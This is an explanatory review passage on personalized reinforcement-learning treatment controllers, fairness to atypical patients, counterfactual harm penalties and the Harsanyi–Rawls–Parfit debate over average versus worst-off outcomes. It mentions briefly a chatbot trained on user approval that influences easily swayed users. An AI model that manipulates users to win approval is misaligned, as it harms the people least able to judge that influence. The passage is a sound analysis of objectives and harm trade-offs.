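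For 96 hours, the policies controlled oxygen, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They made decisions either every 4.8 hours (fixed timing) or at times they chose (adaptive timing). The table shows the mean final organ-failure score (lower is better) and the share of the 70 test patients who did better than under the population policy.

| Policy trained on | Score, fixed | Score, adaptive | Better than population policy, fixed | Better than population policy, adaptive |
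|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole training population | 7.34 | 7.28 | – | – |
| The patient's cluster | 6.61 | 6.55 | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| The patient | 5.63 | 5.87 | 91.4% | 81.4% |

Cluster policies produced about half as much improvement as individual policies. Four other learning algorithms gave similar results, with cluster policies performing better for 60% to 73% of patients. The cluster policy did not outperform the population policy for 20 patients under fixed timing and 24 under adaptive timing. These counts compare the cluster policy with another learned policy rather than with standard care, so they are not harm rates.

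Some of these failures probably reflect imperfect training. Wang and colleagues trained each policy only once, and even policies trained on the test patient's own simulator failed to beat the population policy for 6 and 13 patients. The benefit also depended on the algorithm when policies learned from fixed records instead of by trial and error. Cluster policies beat the population policy for all ten patients with one algorithm, but for only four with a second and three with a third.

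The main limitation is that Wang and colleagues assigned test patients to clusters using models fitted to each patient's full record, which no doctor has when treatment begins. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of a correct match but does not test whether a controller could find one in time. The simulators also learned from the treatments that patients received, so their predictions for other treatments may be wrong.

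### Individual policies from shared records

Miao, Shahbaba and Qu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data*, developed a method, P4L, that learns the groups and the policies together from existing records. It describes each person i by a short list of numbers, u_i, and learns one shared function

Q(s, a; u_i)

that predicts the long-run reward of action a in state s for that person. Everyone's records help to estimate the function, and only u_i is personal. A penalty pulls each person's numbers toward the nearest of K group centers. Since records cover only the treatments that people received, P4L judges each policy by the most pessimistic prediction that is still consistent with the data.

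One test used a simulated cart that has to balance a pole for up to 300 steps, with records from three versions that differed in pole length and pushing force. With K, the number of groups, correctly set to 3, P4L balanced the pole for an average of 192 to 236 steps, depending on the version. A standard method that learned a single policy averaged 132 to 165. Setting K to 4 lowered P4L's range to 128 to 180, which removed most of its advantage.

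Miao and colleagues also used intensive-care records of sepsis patients, with higher rewards for better organ function. P4L's policies scored −5.40, compared with −6.13 for the doctors' decisions and −7.09 and −7.32 for two methods that learned a single policy. The reported standard errors are around 2, so the differences could be due to chance. The scores also come from a simulator trained on the same records.

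P4L's theoretical guarantee is weaker for small groups. The bound on a group's average shortfall from its best policy is proportional to

1 / (p_k √(NT))

where p_k is the group's share, N is the number of people and T is the length of each record. For a 2% group, the bound is 50 times as high as the one for the population average. If developers knew who belonged to the group and trained only on its members' data, the factor would be about 7. Miao and colleagues explain that larger groups can overwhelm smaller ones because their method minimizes the average shortfall. Even a method that gives everyone an individual policy can therefore neglect a minority while it works out what those policies should be.

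### Learning from the best performers

*Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Marrero, 2026) uses the most successful patients in a group as a guide for the others. Chen and Marrero simulated treatment for high blood pressure using survey data that represent about 16.7 million US adults aged 50 to 54. Each patient had an individual disease model, and the controller chose among 21 combinations of up to five drugs at half or standard dose.

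The method has four steps:

1. Divide patients into low, intermediate and high risk using their health at the start.
2. Learn a treatment plan for each patient and predict the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Make the patient with the highest expected outcome in each group the reference.
4. Continue training with a penalty on the difference between the two least similar patients in the group, and pull predictions that are too far from the reference back toward it.

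The table shows quality-adjusted life years, which count years in poor health as less than full years, with later years discounted.

| Risk group | Best-off patient, before and after | Median patient, before and after | Worst-off patient, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32.35 → 32.35 | 31.62 → 32.19 | 29.75 → 31.82 |
| Intermediate | 26.63 → 26.63 | 26.08 → 26.35 | 24.46 → 26.26 |
| High | 19.78 → 19.78 | 18.64 → 19.63 | 17.06 → 19.37 |

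The worst-off patients gained about two years, and the best-off lost nothing. If the original method had already found the best plan for each patient, no extra constraint could have improved on it. The gains therefore suggest that the method had learned too little from its 42 simulated histories per patient, and that the reference made up for some of the missing data. Making up for missing data is useful, but it is not the same as resolving a conflict between patients.

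The fourth step also changes predicted outcomes directly, and a prediction can improve without the patient doing any better. Chen and Marrero acknowledge that errors in these predictions are still a practical problem. Simulating each patient again under the finished plan would show how much of the predicted gain is real. Too strong a penalty also lowered the results, and the grouping leaves out social circumstances and many other illnesses.

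For atypical people, the bigger risk is that patients who look alike at the start can need different treatments. In the earlier example of drugs X and Y, suppose the reference patient is one of the 80 whom X helps. Moving everyone toward that patient's treatment would harm the other 20. The method makes treatment within a group more alike, so it helps only if the group's members respond similarly.

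### People the controller fails to recognize

Bayes' rule cannot identify a type that is missing from the controller's model. If p_c is zero, it stays at zero however the patient responds, and the controller treats the person as the closest known type, even if the fit is poor. Clustering has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues' procedure puts every patient in a cluster of fixed size, so someone unlike all the others is still grouped with ten of them.

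Such mistakes would barely show in the average. Suppose the controller recognizes everyone in the hundred-patient example except the two rare patients, whom it takes for typical. It classifies 98% of patients correctly, and its mean score is 8.52, compared with 7.80 for A, but both rare patients still score −40, as they did under A. Auditors of an adaptive controller therefore have to check recognition separately for each type, which is difficult when nobody has recorded the types. A reward model that takes the user into account can also mistake a user with unusual needs for a typical one.

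Accurate recognition is also no protection against a bad objective, as the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on approval showed.

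## How much average benefit should be given up for the worst-off?

When a controller cannot recognize the people it harms, protecting them usually reduces the benefit to others. In the hundred-patient example, switching from controller A to controller B lowers the mean from 7.80 to 6.42 and spares eight patients from harm. Switching from B to C lowers the mean to 2.80 and spares the other two. Philosophers and economists have debated such trade-offs for decades, mostly for income and social institutions, and their positions imply different objectives.

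### Maximize the average

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines someone choosing between societies, with an equal chance of becoming any member of the one they choose. He argues that a rational person would choose the society with the highest expected utility, which here is the average utility of its members. Equal chances also make the choice impartial, because everyone's interests get the same weight.

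Under controller A, someone with an equal chance of being any of the hundred patients would have a 90% chance of +10, an 8% chance of −5 and a 2% chance of −40. The expected score is 7.80, so Harsanyi's argument seems to favor A. Real patients who do not know their type actually face this uncertainty.

The average objective matches Harsanyi's position only if the reward measures utility. Harsanyi uses "utility" to mean how much an outcome matters to a person, as shown by the risks they would take to get or avoid it. Time in range and thumbs-up ratings may not measure this. If the rare patients' outcome under A were as bad for them as a score of −150, B would have the higher average utility.

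### Give extra weight to the worse-off

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the other would from the city, so maximizing the total benefit favors the suburb. On what Parfit calls the Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, so the other child's smaller benefit may matter more.

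Benefits to the worst-off get extra weight, but a large enough benefit to the better-off can still outweigh them. Parfit gives no formula for the weights and says that "we must simply use our judgement".

Which controller ranks first in the example depends on that judgment. Suppose every patient would have a well-being of 50 under standard care, and a controller's score adds to or subtracts from that level. If the weight given to a small benefit is inversely proportional to a person's level, a benefit to someone at 10 counts six times as much as the same benefit to someone at 60, and A still ranks first, narrowly. If the weight falls with the square of the level, the benefit counts 36 times as much, and B ranks first. C ranks first only if the weight falls with about the thirteenth power of the level.

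CVaR (the mean over the worst outcomes) is a rough version of this view. It also favors the people at the bottom, but it weights everyone in the tail equally and ignores gains outside it.

Like CVaR, the Priority View can overlook people who are harmed but not badly off. It would give less weight to a month lost by one of the healthier prostate cancer patients whom AT50 harmed than to a month lost by a sicker patient whose life was otherwise similar.

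### Put the worst-off first

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999; first published 1971) asks what principles people would choose for a society without knowing their own place in it. He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties and then arrange economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged, a rule he calls the difference principle.

The worst-group objective comes closest to this principle. It compares group averages, much as Rawls compares representative members of social groups. When the three patient types are the groups, it selects C.

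However, Rawls wrote about a society's constitution and its main economic and social arrangements, and he warned that his principles might not work for smaller groups. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974), in a passage Harsanyi quotes, says that the criterion does not apply to "how a doctor should treat his patients". Harsanyi replied that scale cannot make such a difference, since a whole country may have to decide which patients get scarce medical care. But he was objecting to Rawls's principle at any scale, so his reply gives developers no reason to adopt the worst-group objective.

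Rawls also describes when it makes sense to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. The probabilities should be unknown or very unreliable, the chooser should care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options should risk outcomes that are hard to accept. In the example, the developers know each type's share, and typical patients presumably care whether they gain 3 points or 10. Only the third condition is clearly met, because of the risk of −40. A developer who suspects that the data lack a vulnerable type is closer to the situation Rawls describes.

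### Harm nobody

The medical maxim "first, do no harm" suggests that nobody should end up worse off than under the baseline. Otsuka (2025) supports this kind of concern in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, arguing that Rawls and his utilitarian opponents both overlook that it matters morally whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been.

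Of the three controllers, only C respects the limit. The worst-group objective also selects C, but for a different reason. If B gave the rare patients 0 instead of −10, it would harm nobody and have a mean of 6.62. B would then respect the limit, but the worst-group objective would still select C because C's worst group scores +1.

Most treatments harm someone, so researchers often limit the harm rate instead of ruling out harm entirely. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) develops a method that keeps the probability of harming the next patient below a chosen level α. It notes that a policy can meet this limit trivially by treating people at random with probability α. For example, a clinic could give A to a random tenth of its patients and standard care to the rest. This would lower the expected harm rate to 1%, but it would also lower the mean to 0.78.

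A limit on the overall rate may also leave a small group unprotected. For example, a limit of 2% allows controller B, which harms every rare patient.

### Putting a price on harm

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm during training. They illustrate the trade-off with four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two times. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30 (18 + 12), but half of the eight decisions leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 (18 + 11) and reduces that share to a quarter.

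For a patient in recorded state x, they define the harm rate of treatment a relative to a reference treatment a′ as

HR(x; a, a′) = P( Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x )

where Y(a) is the outcome the patient would have under treatment a. This is a counterfactual probability, because it compares two outcomes of which a patient can experience only one. The training method has two stages:

1. Estimate the harm rate for each recorded decision and replace the outcome Y with Y − β · HR, where β is the penalty.
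2. Learn a policy from the adjusted records with fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly estimates each treatment's long-run value by adding its immediate outcome to the best value predicted for the next state.

A developer can also set a limit on total expected harm and maximize the outcome within it. Li and colleagues show that each penalty corresponds to such a limit.

For the hundred patients, the objective is the mean minus β times the harm rate. Switching from A to B lowers the mean by 1.38 points and the harm rate by 0.08, so B is better than A when β exceeds 1.38 / 0.08 = 17.25. Switching from B to C lowers the mean by 3.62 points and the harm rate by 0.02, so C is better than B when β exceeds 181. The group gives up 17.25 points in total for each patient the first switch spares from harm, and 181 for each patient the second spares. The case for the first switch is therefore much stronger,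 but someone who thinks no gain in the mean can justify harming a patient would still make both.

A penalty on the rate treats a loss of half a point the same as a loss of 40 points. Li and colleagues also offer a penalty on the expected size of the loss, which is 1.20 points per patient for A and 0.20 for B. Under this penalty, the choice switches from A to B at β = 1.38 and from B to C at β = 18.1. A developer would have to count each point lost about 19 times as heavily as a point gained to select C.

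Li and colleagues tested the penalty on the rate using 60 months of records for each of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. The policy chose among four groups of drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. The ranges in the table cover three assumptions about how a patient's possible outcomes are related.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
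| β = 3 | 5.32–5.70 | 12.2%–13.0% |
| β = 5 | 5.09–5.25 | 8.1%–11.3% |
| β = 7 | 4.90–5.10 | 6.5%–7.7% |
| Treatments in the records | 3.35 | 38.3% |

A penalty of 3 roughly halved the harm rate and lowered the outcome by 6% to 12%. A penalty of 7 cut the harm rate by more than 70% but lowered the outcome by 16% to 19%. Both policies still had much better estimated outcomes than the recorded treatments.

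These rates are calculated over decisions rather than people. In the four-patient example, harm in half the decisions could mean that two patients are harmed twice or that all four are harmed once. A patient could also be harmed by one decision and still benefit overall. A developer who wants to protect a minority would have to add up each person's gains and losses over the whole treatment.

### Why data alone cannot reveal the harm rate

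Suppose a treatment raises the average outcome from 50 to 55, and outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 both with and without it. The share of patients harmed depends on the correlation ρ between each person's two possible outcomes. Li and colleagues' formula for this case is

HR = Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation under the treatment, r′ and σ′ are those under the reference, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

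| Correlation ρ | Patients harmed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0 | 36% |
| −1 | 40% |

With a correlation of 1, everyone gains exactly 5 points. With lower correlations, some people gain much more and others lose. A trial observes only one outcome per patient, so it would produce the same data in every row. A larger trial would not help, as in Kallus's example of the redesigned website.

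The same problem affects the drastic treatment from the first section, which cures 80% of patients and kills the 20% who are allergic to it. Half of all patients would survive untreated. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) uses the same numbers and gets a harm rate of 10% by assuming that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would survive untreated. The rate would be 0% if every allergic patient would have died anyway, and 20% if they would all have survived.

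Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a plausible range of correlations. In their HIV results, however, the policy without a penalty has the same harm rate at all three correlations, even though the formula generally gives a different rate for each. The reported ranges therefore probably understate the uncertainty. The formula also assumes a particular shape for the relationship between the two outcomes, which the data cannot confirm either.

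### Leveling down

If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be good in at least one respect, even when this makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. His example is blinding everyone who can see, which would remove an inequality without helping anyone who is blind.

Suppose a modified version of C gives every patient +1. Compared with C, typical patients each lose 2 points and nobody gains. An objective that minimizes the gap between groups would still rank the modified version above C. It would rank standard care for everyone just as high, since that also leaves no gap. The worst-group objective ranks C and the modified version equally.

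The Priority View avoids the problem because it depends on how well off people are, not on how they compare with others. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who struggle to breathe whether or not anyone is lower down. A developer can also fix the worst-group objective by breaking ties in favor of the next-worst group, as in a version of Rawls's principle that Harsanyi describes. This would select C over the modified version.

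Some egalitarians accept the objection's premise but deny that it defeats their view. The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, says that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than one where everyone is. But he does not think anyone should blind the sighted, because equality is not all that matters. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that the objection can be resisted. Parfit found the objection forceful but not decisive, though he argues (Parfit 2012) that egalitarians cannot escape it just by saying that leveling down is worse overall. A less controversial conclusion for developers is that a smaller gap between groups is not evidence of improvement unless someone is better off.

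### Large sacrifices for small gains

Harsanyi's main objection to Rawls's principle of putting the worst-off first is that it can require enormous sacrifices for almost no benefit. He imagines a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and could recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under Rawls's principle, the doctor would treat the cancer patient, even though treating the otherwise healthy patient would maximize the average benefit.

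Rawls considers a similar objection in which a billion dollars for the better-off depends on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He replies that such cases cannot arise in a real society that also guarantees equal liberties and fair opportunities. But a dosing algorithm has no comparable constraints. In an earlier case, the worst-group objective lowered every typical patient's outcome by 7 points to raise another group's from −50 to −49.9.

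Minimax regret avoids that result because it compares each group's outcome with the best outcome that group could have had. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) discusses this approach for groups whose outcomes are noisier than others'. Among the hundred patients, however, minimax regret still selects C.

| Regret | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patients | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Sensitive patients | 9 | 0 | 3 |
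| Rare patients | 41 | 11 | 0 |
| Largest | 41 | 11 | 7 |

This objective treats a typical patient's missed gain like a rare patient's loss. It also ignores group size, so the choice would be the same with a million typical patients and two rare ones. The Priority View accounts for group size more naturally, because enough small benefits to other people can outweigh one large loss.

### Which baseline?

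A rule against harm favors whichever option is the baseline for measuring harm. If a clinic already uses controller A, switching to C makes 90 patients worse off and only ten better off, so the rule would protect the typical patients' extra benefit even though A harms other patients.

Changing the baseline after every improvement can cause a different problem. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct an example with three options for latent tuberculosis, an infection that is not yet active. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

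| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Between half and two thirds of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and between half and two thirds do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But between two thirds and five sixths do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. If a clinic switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, because each switch helped at least as many patients as it harmed, most patients would end up worse off than with no treatment.

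Sawant and Stensrud favor comparing average utilities, which cannot produce such a circle. By that definition, though, controller A is harmless because its mean is above zero. Developers can therefore miss a harmed minority unless they apply the definition to each group separately. A fixed baseline also prevents the clinic from drifting, but someone has to justify the choice.

Avoiding harm can also increase deaths. Suppose the drastic treatment cured 82% of patients, while a gentle one that harmed nobody cured 80%. A policy that gave enough weight to harm would choose the gentle treatment, and two more patients in every hundred would die. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes this point about policies that treat counterfactual harm as a special kind of loss. It adds that nobody can check directly which patients such a policy has spared from harm.

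Defenders can reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. For two treatments with yes-or-no outcomes, Kallus notes that the policy with the highest average also minimizes the share of people who would have done better with the treatment they did not get. So the average and the harm rate conflict in that case only because a rule against harm treats the status quo as special.

### Who should choose, and what should they disclose?

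The choice of β is a moral judgment, and technical skill gives developers no special authority to make it. If patients can use different controllers, an informed patient could decide whether a 90% chance of +10 is worth a 2% chance of −40. If everyone must use the same controller, or patients cannot consent, a hospital or regulator that answers to the people affected should decide. A body accountable to users should also make this choice for chatbots, because the users who are easiest to influence may be the least able to judge whether that influence is good for them.

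Whoever decides needs to know what would be lost under each option. In the prostate cancer simulations, for instance, robust training reduced the average benefit by about two months under the original model but prevented much more harm when conditions changed. Developers should report the baseline, the objective and the alternatives they rejected. They should also estimate how many people are harmed and how much they lose, and give a range for the harm rate with the assumptions behind it.

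They would tell patients that controller B has an average benefit of 6.42 points, but that about 2 in 100 people will do 10 points worse than under standard care, and nobody can yet identify those people in advance. They would add that another controller is expected to harm nobody but has an average benefit of only 2.80 points.
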